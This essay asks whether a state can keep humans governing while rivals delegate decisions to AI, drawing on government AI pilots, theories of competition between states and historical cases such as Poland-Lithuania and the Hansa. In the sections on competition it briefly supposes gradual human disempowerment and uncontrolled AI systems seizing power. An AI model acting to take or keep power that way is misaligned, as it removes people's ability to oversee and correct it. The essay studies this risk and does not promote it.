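# What could keep humans governing a state while other states delegate decisions to AI

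## What does it mean for humans to govern a state that uses AI?

Governments have used computers to calculate taxes and pay pensions for decades, and most now use artificial intelligence as well. In the survey behind the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 member countries, mostly wealthy democracies, reported using AI in at least one area of government. This figure doesn't show who governs, because the OECD counts a ministry as using AI whether the AI searches its files, drafts its letters or decides who receives money.

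A *holdout state* keeps humans in effective control of its main government decisions while rival states delegate theirs to AI. It may still use AI widely. A *delegating state* lets AI systems make important government decisions without a human who can in practice understand and reverse them. *Effective control* is the ability of officials to understand a decision, refuse it and replace it with another. *Formal authority* is the legal right to do so. A minister can keep formal authority long after losing effective control, for example when nobody left in the ministry can work out the consequences of a different decision.

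### A scale of delegation

Suppose a welfare ministry must divide a fixed annual budget among housing, disability and child benefits, and change the division when claims exceed the forecast. Parts of this work are already candidates for agentic AI, which uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks without a human instruction at each step. The World Economic Forum (2026) lists eligibility assessment and fraud detection among the processes that suit it. The ministry could delegate more or less of its work to such a system.

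| Degree of delegation | What the AI system does with the benefits budget | What is left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Forecasts claims and shows where spending will exceed the plan | Devising the options and choosing one |
| Recommends | Proposes a new division of the money, with reasons | Accepting, amending or rejecting it before anything changes |
| Acts unless vetoed | Schedules the new division to take effect in ten days | Stopping it within the ten days |
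| Acts and reports | Moves the money, then sends the ministry an account | Reversing the change afterwards |
| Acts without review | Moves the money continually | Setting the total and the general aim |

The minister has the same formal authority in every row. The law makes her responsible for the budget and lets her change it at any time. Effective control is easier to lose, and the point at which she loses it depends on facts about the ministry that don't appear on an organisation chart.

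Humans can stop governing even at the stage where AI only recommends decisions. For example, if a ministry has disbanded the unit of economists who estimated the cost of alternatives, the minister can reject the AI system's proposal but can replace it only with last year's figures.

A veto is hard to use when there are too many decisions to review. Suppose the system also proposes 200,000 changes to individual awards each month, and 50 reviewers each read 30 files a day. In 20 working days they read 30,000 files, or 15 per cent. The other 170,000 changes take effect without anyone having reviewed them. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any large programme. Reviewing every change would take about 280 more reviewers, which would use up much of the saving that justified the system. Whether reviewers catch the errors in the files they do read is a separate empirical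 question, which belongs with the laws on oversight. If the system acts first and reports later, tenants will have passed the money to their landlords before officials can object, and undoing the decision means reclaiming money the tenants no longer have.

Effective control of a state belongs to the whole chain of officials, including those who work under ministers. Ministers have never fully understood their budgets. They sign what civil servants prepare, and a minister who relies on 200 economists is perhaps no more in command than one who relies on a model. But in a human ministry, somebody worked out each figure and can explain it, refuse to go along with it, and recalculate it on different assumptions. A state loses effective control when no person in the chain can do these things.

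A state has delegated a decision, in the sense that matters here, when the decision is important and the people in office could not take it back. Acting without review is not enough by itself. Many countries raise pensions each year by a formula tied to prices, and no official reconsiders the result, but legislators can read the formula and repeal it.

### Three ways of holding out

A state could keep humans in government by avoiding AI altogether. It could also use AI in every office, but only to make recommendations, and leave every important decision to officials. Or it could reserve only certain functions for humans, such as war, lawmaking, the courts and the budget, and let AI systems run the rest.

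Not using AI at all is the simplest policy to check, but it probably sacrifices the most, since the state gives up AI's help as well as delegation. Hardly any state is attempting it. The OECD found no member or candidate country with a blanket ban on generative AI in government, although some restrict particular systems, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek. A state that uses AI freely but reserves decisions for humans must keep enough competent people to actually make those decisions, as the calculation about reviewers above shows.

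If a state reserves only certain functions for humans, the decisions it delegates to AI can still shape the ones it reserves. For example, parliament might keep control of the benefits budget while AI systems decide the claims. The sum that parliament votes would then depend largely on thousands of eligibility decisions that no legislator or official made. Courts could be in a similar position if an AI system assembled the file for every case they heard.

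Humans can govern a state without making up most of its workforce. Thirty officials who direct a thousand AI agents still govern if they can understand, refuse and replace what the agents produce, whereas ten thousand clerks who carry out a system's decisions do not. Faisal Al Hawi, an official at Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which runs the emirate's digital programme, drew the same distinction in The National's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026). He wants a workforce "that is not purely human, that is human plus agents", but holds that judgment and decisions stay with people. An assurance about jobs is therefore little evidence of human control. When Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Emirati minister of cabinet affairs, said that agentic AI "does not replace people", as quoted in Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public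 services*, he left open who would make the decisions.

### How far governments had gone by late 2026

As of late November 2026, there is no public record of a government that lets AI make important decisions without review. On this evidence, no state meets the definition of a delegating state, and the holdout, which needs delegating rivals, is also hypothetical. The record is mostly official statements and press coverage about civil administration, so it is a poor guide to armed forces and intelligence services.

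The OECD has the broadest count of how governments use AI, though its data stop at the end of 2024 and omit Germany and the United States. Of the 36 countries covered, 31 used AI for internal processes and 27 for public services, but only 13 used it for policymaking and 12 for oversight and accountability. Most of the OECD's examples are systems that inform or recommend. Alice, a Brazilian system, scans public purchases for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it checked nearly 191,000 purchases and prompted 203 audits, on contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Parlex, a British system, finds what members of parliament have said on a subject so that ministers can prepare. The OECD describes governments as cautious with generative AI too, preferring to help their staff rather than automate decisions.

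Written commitments to use AI cautiously are hard to verify. Only 11 of the 36 countries audit AI systems after deployment, and 6 keep an open register of their algorithms. Without an audit, a government can hardly tell whether its officials correct a system or merely sign what it produces.

AI agents have since made the question more important. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government described systems for which a person sets the goal and the boundaries instead of directing each step. Its members, writing in their own names, think that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements to govern them. *The Agentic State* (2025), a more enthusiastic white paper, outlines a public administration in which AI systems "act with minimal human intervention". It has chapters on rulemaking and leadership as well as on services.

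Federal agencies in the United States were far from that. In a speech reported by MeriTalk in November 2026, Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service and is also a senior official at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, said that staff at that agency and its parent department could use AI models in a browser to compare and analyse documents, but had no agents. America.gov, a single entry point for federal information, opened in September, and passport renewal and Medicare enrolment are to be added. Gleason had used an agent successfully herself, but as a taxpayer. It pursued a refund from the District of Columbia by uploading a missing utility bill and telephoning the city, which had yet to decide on the refund.

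According to PYMNTS, more than half of federal agencies are planning pilots with AI agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching an agent off. Cities are experimenting with agents too. Boston's chief information officer uses one to analyse city data at high speed and inform policymakers.

Albania made the boldest claim and has since retreated from it. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as minister for public procurement. Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, and the government gave no details of human oversight. Taken literally, this would have put billions in public contracts at or near the top of the scale. But McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that the state would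 not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella.

Diella was then an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. The procurement system had not yet been built. In May 2026 Rama said that local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had cleared them, and building could start, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. By November the plan was more modest. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reported that AI would analyse risk and prepare documentation, and that a second system, Gjoni, would join Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also conceded that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

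That is a real change, though a bidder's right to inspect a decision is weaker than an official's power to reverse it. Diella, the avatar Rama had recommended as incorruptible, also has people behind it. The agency that created it was under investigation over rigged tenders, according to a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that appeared in 24 Ore's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*.

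Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates, has gone further in practice, but only in a narrow area. In early 2025 it said it aimed to automate all government operations by 2027, according to Arab News' *Abu Dhabi partners with Microsoft, G42* (2025). In November 2026 it announced Machine-Readable Government, a project with the American company OpenAI that converts written regulations into a format an AI system can process. The system checks each application against the rules and produces an outcome with a link to the clause behind it. The first use is food imports. Complex cases that took a few days to a week now take minutes, Al Hawi told The National. The project is so far "a single pilot", according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

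Accounts of who decides in that pilot do not quite match. Al Hawi says the system does the preliminary work and presents its findings to an official, which makes its role one of recommending. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi, OpenAI launch world's first AI-native government initiative* reported that routine cases can run autonomously around the clock and that officials retain responsibility for final decisions. If both statements are true, officials will be responsible only formally for some final decisions, because no official will have looked at them. The link to the clause does help, because an official who goes back to a case can see which rule produced the result.

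The emirate does not intend the system to decide alone in high-stakes areas, or where a case materially affects a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. A decision on a benefits claim would therefore involve a human. But construction permits and business licences are among the next uses, and losing a licence can take away someone's livelihood, so it matters who decides which cases need a human, and how.

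The federal government of the UAE has the larger plan. In April 2026 Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum announced that half of federal sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Mohammed bin Rashid reveals new UAE government framework to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), a dispatch from the state news agency, WAM. The strategy his cabinet approved in November uses weaker wording, describing models "supported by" agentic AI across half of operations, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Translations also differ, with The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) using "assistive AI" where WAM has "Agentic AI" for the same announcement. Whether the target is plausible depends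 on which is meant. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at a finance company, said that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, but that trust and accountability problems still held back full autonomy in complex areas.

Much of the first phase of the UAE's agentic AI programme went into training, assessing services and choosing priorities, with selected projects due to start in the next phase, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*. Mira, an assistant through which people will deal with federal offices, opens in March 2027. The cabinet has an AI Advisor, unveiled in September 2026, which consists of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and draft laws and give ministers recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed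 bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Ministers remain free to disregard these recommendations.

Ministers can formally overrule the agents in their departments as well, since the minister or head of each federal body leads its agentic AI team, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). But reading the files first takes time, and the way ministers are assessed discourages it. Sheikh Mohammed said in April that the government would assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change and their speed in carrying it out.

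## Why would competition push states to delegate decisions to AI?

States can put pressure on one another to adopt AI, just as a prime minister puts pressure on his ministers by grading them on how quickly they adopt it. If AI systems ran a rival's ministries, industries and armed forces better than people could, a government that kept people in charge would have to worry about falling behind, whatever its own citizens preferred. No state has yet faced such a rival, so the case for expecting this pressure rests on theories of competition between states, the history of older technologies, and arguments about what AI will be able to do.

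### Selection and emulation

Competition can spread a practice by selection or by emulation. Under *selection*, rivals conquer, absorb or outgrow less competitive states or institutions. Under *emulation*, a state copies a rival's practices because it fears falling behind.

If one way of making decisions makes states richer or stronger, and the advantage lasts long enough to build up, that practice comes to cover a growing share of the world. This is selection, and it can happen without a war and without any government changing its mind. For example, suppose a delegating state and a holdout start with equal-sized economies, and the delegating state's grows by 4 per cent a year while the holdout's grows by 2 (the rates are invented). After 35 years the holdout's economy has doubled, but its share of the combined total has fallen from a half to about a third. Its generals will probably be unhappy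 with that, even if its citizens are content.

Emulation starts when a government sees a rival doing well, or expects it to, and credits a particular practice. The government then adopts that practice before suffering any defeat. This can happen within a few years, and the government can be wrong about what the practice achieves. Leaders might delegate decisions to AI because they fear that delegation works, long before anyone knows whether it does. Selection threatens the survival of a state that refuses to delegate, while emulation leaves the state intact but ends human control of it.

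In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi suggests that farming may have spread through competition. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen for the whole species. Assadi calls such an outcome an *evolutionary future*, meaning one that competition drives in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He offers this only as a plausible account of the transition, and he admitted in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that the evidence about what early farmers wanted is thin because they left no memoirs.

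Political institutions can spread in the same way. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argued that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other forms of organisation. They rationalised their economies, including weights and measures, which was associated with a greater capacity to wage war.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises Allan Dafoe's argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that people can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, but economic and military competition constrain what happens at the largest scale. A state that declines to delegate decisions to AI, even though delegating makes its rivals stronger, is making a local choice of this kind. The theory doesn't specify whether such a state could hold out for ten years or three hundred, which is most of what matters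 to the people living there.

*Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) applies the idea to the internal structure of states. Under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote. A technology that looks beneficial can therefore leave people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat their people less equally. AI could have this effect even if every individual use were welcome. Officials might like a system that drafts their regulations and checks their calculations, but the same system might later make states without those officials stronger than states that keep them.

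### Two centuries of technology adoption

The claim that competition pushes states towards new technology is partly testable. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tried to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They examined twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to the late 2000s. Their data contain more than 90,000 observations, each covering one technology in one country in one year.

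Milner and Solstad's explanation is the distribution of power among states. They measured its concentration with an index that rises with the sum of the states' squared shares of total capabilities. The sum is 0.25 if four states each hold a quarter, and 0.52 if one holds 70 per cent and the other three hold 10 per cent each. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, that is, when there were more states of comparable strength. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption and helped to predict them. The pattern remained after they accounted for technology spreading between neighbouring countries.

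New technology usually hurts some people, who lobby the government to block it. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies spread. A government will override the lobby only if it has a strong reason, such as a foreign threat. Stalin gave this reason in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or "go under."

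Milner and Solstad set the reasoning out as a formal model. A government chooses a level of support, *s*, for a new technology. Some groups at home pay it, in money or votes, to support the technology, and others pay it to refuse. Then, with probability *p*, the country gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is a random draw from a range running from −*γ* to *γ*. A larger *γ* means that states differ more in strength. If the two are far apart, the weaker one backs down. If they are close, both escalate, and the country's chance of winning rises with *s*. The competitiveness of the system is

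*τ* = *p* / *γ*

and the government's chosen level of support rises with *τ*. When *γ* is small, the other state is likely to be of similar strength, so a small gain in capability has a good chance of changing the result. If *γ* doubles and *p* stays the same, each extra unit of support is worth half as much in the dispute. The politics at home shift too. A company that stands to lose from the technology also loses if the country does, so it offers the government less to block adoption when disputes are likely.

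In a state deciding whether to delegate, civil servants, judges and voters who want people to stay in charge would be in the same position as that company. They may be right about what is good for the country, yet their arguments may count for less each time a rival becomes more threatening.

The study has limits as a guide to AI, though. Its technologies are tools, and a country that bought tractors didn't give up any decisions. A holdout can adopt AI widely without delegating decisions to it, so evidence that competition speeds up adoption is only indirect evidence that it would speed up delegation. The model also assumes that the technology makes the state stronger. Whether replacing human decision-makers does so is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between, say, air defence and housing policy. Milner and Solstad also say they are explaining worldwide waves of adoption,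 not why one country adopts faster than another, which is what a particular holdout would want to know.

The finding suggests that several delegating states of similar strength would put more pressure on a holdout than one or two dominant ones. Dominant states may also find it easier to agree to keep a technology to themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But a state under little pressure to adopt can still be unsafe. In the model, a state facing a much stronger rival has little reason to improve, because a small improvement wouldn't save it from having to back down.

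### The argument applied to AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to be one cause of *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step rather than in a sudden takeover. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may be at a disadvantage against countries that give more power to AI. If moving first brings advantages in military affairs, economic planning and diplomacy, governments will want to delegate early, before they know much about the risks.

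The argument assumes that AI systems will become better or cheaper than people at most of what a state does, including making decisions. If they do, requiring a human to understand and approve each decision puts a state at a disadvantage. If they remain good at analysis but unreliable when they act alone, a state that uses AI only for advice could match or beat rivals that delegate decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue from expected capabilities and incentives, and they don't measure how large the disadvantage would be. Their claim that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not" is a prediction, and it is stronger than anything Milner and Solstad's data can support.

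States can also emulate a rival just because they believe its administration works better. Analysts already compare bureaucracies as part of the contest over AI. Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* describes China's digital government as "incredibly effective" and says the United States lacks a clear vision of what an AI-enabled bureaucracy would look like. That comparison doesn't cover delegating decisions to AI, but an official who reads it has a reason to ask for whatever the rival has, and may not distinguish digital services from delegated decisions.

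Governments would have reasons to delegate even without a foreign rival. AI systems work around the clock and may cost less than officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems a ruler can control don't take bribes, build power bases of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A leader might delegate for these reasons but cite foreign competition in public because it sounds more respectable. If so, peace with other states would do little to keep humans in government.

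Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least power. Any limit on AI that sacrifices a lot of value also gives companies and officials a strong incentive to get round it. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that would depend on many countries adopting them together.

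This warning applies most strongly to a state that avoids AI altogether. A state that uses AI in every ministry but has officials make the decisions gives up only the extra benefit of delegating, which might be small. Even in the warning's worst case, the abstaining countries still exist. They have lost relative power, as the holdout with 2 per cent growth did, and the consequences depend on how the stronger states use their power.

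### What could stop the pressure?

Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that would otherwise give an advantage, because it would hold a monopoly on force and no competitor could gain by ignoring the ban.

Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same result among separate states. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves. States would find it harder to agree on limits to delegation, since each would need to know what the others' ministries were doing.

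The remaining condition is a strong *defensive advantage*, which exists when holding territory or independence takes far fewer resources than taking it away. A state with this advantage can fall behind its competitors and still decide how it lives. Assadi adds that a group might compete hard for as long as it must, then put its own values into practice once it is safe. For a state, this would mean delegating decisions to AI now and restoring human government later.

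Delegating now and planning to restore human government later looks risky. After years of delegation, the people who were supposed to restore it might no longer be able to, or might not want to. Assadi points out that competition can change what people value. If so, it would already have shaped a later generation's free choice.

Of the three conditions, only a defensive advantage could protect a holdout standing alone. Coordination would be better for the holdout than conquest, but it needs the consent of other states. A world government could come about through conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi considers whether a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to 95. If that country had delegated its decisions to AI and then conquered the rest, it would end both competition between states and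 the holdout.

Assadi turns the conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone thinks it 80 per cent likely that no world government will form. If none does, she thinks it 70 per cent likely that states will fail to coordinate strongly, and if they do fail, 60 per cent likely that defence will have no strong advantage. Her bound is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent. These figures are invented, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular ones. He uses the bound to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the risk. If she keeps her first two estimates and wants a bound below 5 per cent, she has to be more than 91 per cent sure that defence will have a strong advantage when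 there is neither a world government nor strong coordination.

The bound rests on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. If its probability in that case were only 50 per cent, the same inputs would give 0.17 instead of 0.34. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or that uncontrolled AI systems seize power first. Assadi corrects for this in a footnote by multiplying the result by one minus that chance. A 10 per cent chance, for example, would lower 0.34 to 0.30. But the true figure could also be higher than the bound, because the presence of a condition doesn't guarantee success. A world government might never use its power to stop the competition, or might break up.

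The 0.34 figure is not the chance that human government ends. Under Assadi's definition, a generation that deliberately handed power to AI systems with fixed goals would have chosen its future, even though no human would govern afterwards. Humans could also still govern a state even if competition had shaped almost all of the world.

### Why one holdout needs less than the whole world

Assadi's formula is about the direction of the world as a whole. A state that keeps humans governing can survive as a protected exception without changing that direction, while competition determines how everyone else lives.

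His own example is the people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from arable land on the major continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. The sea gave the Andamanese a strong defensive advantage that they had done nothing to create, and some of them still live as hunter-gatherers today, long after farming reshaped the rest of the world. Ships can now reach the islands, so stronger societies must also have left the Andamanese alone, either because they had little to gain by interfering or because they chose not to.

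A state is a much larger and more tempting target than a band of hunter-gatherers, and it needs trade, energy and computer chips from outside. Still, the example shows that a group can last a very long time without being competitive if something keeps its competitors away or uninterested. For a modern state, that might be weapons, terrain, allies or a role that other states find useful.

Competition strong enough to remove most of the states that keep humans in government may still not remove all of them, especially if there are many. Suppose there are ten such states, and each has a 10 per cent chance of lasting a century. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The real chance would be lower, because a new weapon or a trade embargo could hit all ten at once.

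A state that survived on these terms would have little influence. In their discussion of culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but whose place within modern states is marginal. A holdout might similarly keep a functioning parliament but have very little say over the climate, the seas or the rules of trade.

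### Practices that last despite competition

Assadi himself raises the objection that modern states keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, and that these practices rarely disappear as a result. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably give them more energy and less illness from pollution. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. States may likewise be able to keep human ministers, even if doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

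Assadi accepts that choice and imitation count for more than selection in the modern world, but gives two reasons why this may not last. One is that it depends on wealth. Most people now live far above subsistence, which leaves room for costly preferences. Assadi told Hear This Idea that his opinions about a rebellion in Russia hardly affect his survival, whereas a subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will go hungry. But if there is a limit to the wealth that people can extract from fixed resources, growth in income per person must eventually stop, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Digital minds, if they ever exist and count as part of the population, could bring this about quickly, because they would be easy to copy.

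His other reason is the pace of technological change. Selection needs time to favour the institutions that suit a given level of technology, and for two centuries technology has changed before selection could finish. If change slows or stops, the same practices will stay advantageous long enough to spread everywhere.

Both replies are about the long run, and they are weaker against a holdout that hopes to last thirty or fifty years. Rich states have a surplus now and could spend some of it on keeping people in government. By Assadi's reasoning, fast progress in AI would also leave less time for selection to make states converge on any one way of governing. But it could open large gaps in wealth and military power within a few years, and a state that fell behind might collapse quickly instead of going through the slow decline that selection usually involves. Unless that happens, emulation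 is the more immediate danger, because a government can persuade itself to delegate while it is still rich and secure.

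## Have states survived with institutions that put them at a disadvantage?

The theory of selection does not predict how quickly uncompetitive states decline. Several European states kept institutions that left them slower or weaker than their neighbours, and their histories give some evidence of how long decline can take. Poland-Lithuania is the best known of those that disappeared.

### Poland-Lithuania and the single-member veto

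From 1569, Poland and Lithuania shared a king and a parliament, the Sejm. The king couldn't pass laws without the Sejm's approval, and nobles often treated him as an equal. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Why Poland-Lithuania Disappeared*, when the king summoned one noble to the Sejm to explain his part in a feud, the noble refused, saying "I am not a slave but a Polish gentleman".

From the middle of the seventeenth century, any member of the Sejm could use the *liberum veto* ("free veto") by calling out "I do not allow!", which ended the session and voided every law it had already passed. The justification was that all nobles were equal, so a law needed the consent of each of them. Władysław Siciński was probably the first to use the veto, in 1652. About a third of the roughly 150 Sejms that met between 1573 and 1763 passed no legislation, mostly because of the veto.

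Russia or Prussia needed to bribe only one deputy whenever they wanted to stop Poland-Lithuania from passing a new tax or enlarging its army. From 1717 the law limited the Polish-Lithuanian army to 24,000 men, while Prussia, with a much smaller population, had well over 100,000 by the 1750s.

The nobles who defended Poland's system did benefit from it. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, credits the country's institutions with protecting the nobility's freedom and property, accommodating religious and ideological diversity, and limiting the king's discretionary power. Peasants had little share in these benefits. But the nobles were in roughly the same position as citizens of a state that declines to delegate decisions to AI, who would also be giving up national strength for a form of government they valued.

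Russia, Prussia and Austria took about 30 per cent of the country's territory in 1772, in the first of three partitions. The Sejm that met from 1788 to 1792 tried to reform the state. It avoided the veto by meeting as a confederation, a form of assembly that decided by majority. Its constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto, gave townspeople political rights closer to those of nobles, and put peasants under the government's protection.

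The constitution lasted little more than a year. Russia had been fighting the Ottoman Empire while the Sejm deliberated, but it made peace in January 1792 and invaded Poland that May, with the support of Polish nobles who wanted the old system back. Prussia, Poland's ally since 1790, declined to help and joined Russia in the second partition in 1793. After a failed uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria took the rest of the country in 1795. Poland didn't become independent again until 1918.

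Poland was first partitioned 120 years after the veto was first used, and the country was gone four years after it abolished the veto. The reform probably hastened the end, because a Poland that could raise taxes and soldiers would have threatened neighbours who benefited from its weakness. A holdout that planned to keep human government for now and delegate later, if it fell too far behind, could run into the same problem, because its rivals would have a reason to act before the change took effect. Any rule that lets individuals stop a decision also gives outsiders somebody to bribe or threaten, as the bribed deputies show.

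Poland-Lithuania is poor evidence that inefficient institutions alone destroy states, because it also had three strong neighbours and few natural borders. Other states with similar rules did much better.

### Switzerland and the Dutch Republic

Before 1798 Switzerland was even less centralised than Poland-Lithuania. Its cantons sent delegates with fixed instructions to a common assembly, which had no standing army and usually couldn't force a canton to do anything. Mountains made the country hard to invade. Its neighbours also hired Swiss soldiers in large numbers. The French crown had done so by treaty since the sixteenth century, and if it had invaded Switzerland it would have been attacking its own supplier of troops.

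These protections didn't always work. France invaded in 1798 and imposed a centralised republic, which functioned so badly that Napoleon gave the cantons back much of their power in 1803. In 1815 the great powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality, since each preferred Swiss control of the Alpine passes to a rival's. The Swiss replaced their loose alliance with a federal state in 1848, while the neighbouring monarchies were busy with revolutions. Poland's reformers had also acted while their most dangerous neighbour was distracted, but the distraction ended too soon. The Swiss kept shared rule, with an executive of seven equal members, and dropped the parts of the old system that had made common action so difficult.

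The Dutch Republic had something close to the Polish veto. Each of its seven provinces had one vote in the common assembly, and in principle all seven had to agree to war, peace and new taxes. It still became a leading power of the seventeenth century. Spruyt points out that it had about 1.5 million people, no more than Venice, and that it fought larger states successfully before it acquired an empire.

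The Dutch Republic survived largely because it could raise money. The merchants who ran Dutch towns also lent to the government, so lenders expected repayment and accepted low interest. One province, Holland, paid more than half of the common costs and could usually lead the others. The Dutch could also use water for defense. When a French army invaded in 1672, they flooded a strip of low land and stopped the army before it reached Amsterdam, and they soon had allies against France. In the winter of 1794–95 another French army crossed the frozen rivers, and the republic fell in 1795, the same year that Poland disappeared. The Dutch regained their independence in 1813, but under a prince who soon became king.

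The Dutch survived under shared rule for about two centuries, and the Swiss for much longer. But they needed advantages that their constitutions didn't provide. They had favourable terrain, credit or useful neighbours, while the Poles had very little of any of these. A state that kept humans governing while others delegated decisions to AI would have to work out what comparable advantages it had.

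### Why city leagues disappeared

Spruyt asked why one form of state spread across Europe at the expense of others. Around 1300 there were three promising ways to organise a territory that increasingly depended on trade: the sovereign territorial state, such as France or England; the city-state, such as Venice; and the city league. The largest league, the Hansa, linked 160 to 200 towns and controlled most of northern Europe's trade.

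The territorial states didn't have an advantage in size or wealth at first. In the mid-fifteenth century, the revenue of Venice and its mainland possessions was 60 per cent higher than that of France. Genoa could, by some estimates, raise an army of 40,000 in 1295, whereas the French standing army after the Hundred Years War numbered about 14,000.

The Hansa suffered because nobody could make binding commitments on its behalf. Its parliament made decisions, but each town chose whether to carry them out. The league punished business partnerships with outsiders by the loss of two fingers, but it never agreed on a currency. When it made peace with England in 1437, the Prussian towns refused to sign, and the league insisted that they receive the English concessions anyway. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns so that they would know which ships were entitled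 to privileges. The league refused because it feared that England would make separate deals with the members.

Other rulers therefore had good reasons to prefer dealing with territorial states, whose kings could answer for their subjects within known borders. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the league but let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as individual cities. Though far weaker than the league at its height, those cities remained independent for many more years. The Hansa ended as towns left it for the protection of territorial rulers or became small states of their own, not through any particular military defeat. German princes also copied the administration of the larger kingdoms.

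War clearly mattered too. Spruyt's later survey, *War, Trade, and State Formation* (2007), sets out the argument that massed infantry, gunpowder and expensive fortifications forced rulers to raise more revenue and build the administration to collect it. Spruyt also reports the objection that war was not the only cause, because some Norman and French administrative reforms came before the great changes in weapons.

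A holdout would already have the recognition from other states that the Hansa lacked, and its officials would understand its agreements and could answer for them. A delegating state might lack such officials if its ministers couldn't explain why its AI systems had signed a treaty or whether those systems would keep it. But if delegating states came to negotiate with one another in minutes, they might lose patience with a partner whose cabinet meets once a week. Spruyt's evidence doesn't show which of these would matter more, but it suggests that a holdout should worry about how other states deal with it as well as about its army.

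### What Japan, Siam and Qing China copied

In the nineteenth century several Asian governments faced rivals with better ships, weapons and administration, and had to decide how much to copy. Japan copied the most. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and in 1868 reformers, many of them samurai, overthrew the shogun's government. Over the next two decades they abolished the feudal domains, built a national army and school system, and wrote a constitution that borrowed heavily from Prussia's. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and then annexed Korea.

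Japan kept its independence, but the samurai lost their stipends, their domains and their monopoly on bearing arms. A state that keeps humans governing is trying to avoid a similar outcome, in which the state survives but the people who governed it lose power.

Siam, now Thailand, changed less and gave up land. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, hired foreign advisers and replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials, but he remained an absolute monarch. France and Britain took large territories on the edges of his kingdom between 1893 and 1909. But in 1896 they agreed to leave the central river basin alone, because both preferred a Siamese buffer to a common border between their colonies. Poland had also stood between rivals, but its neighbours agreed to divide it.

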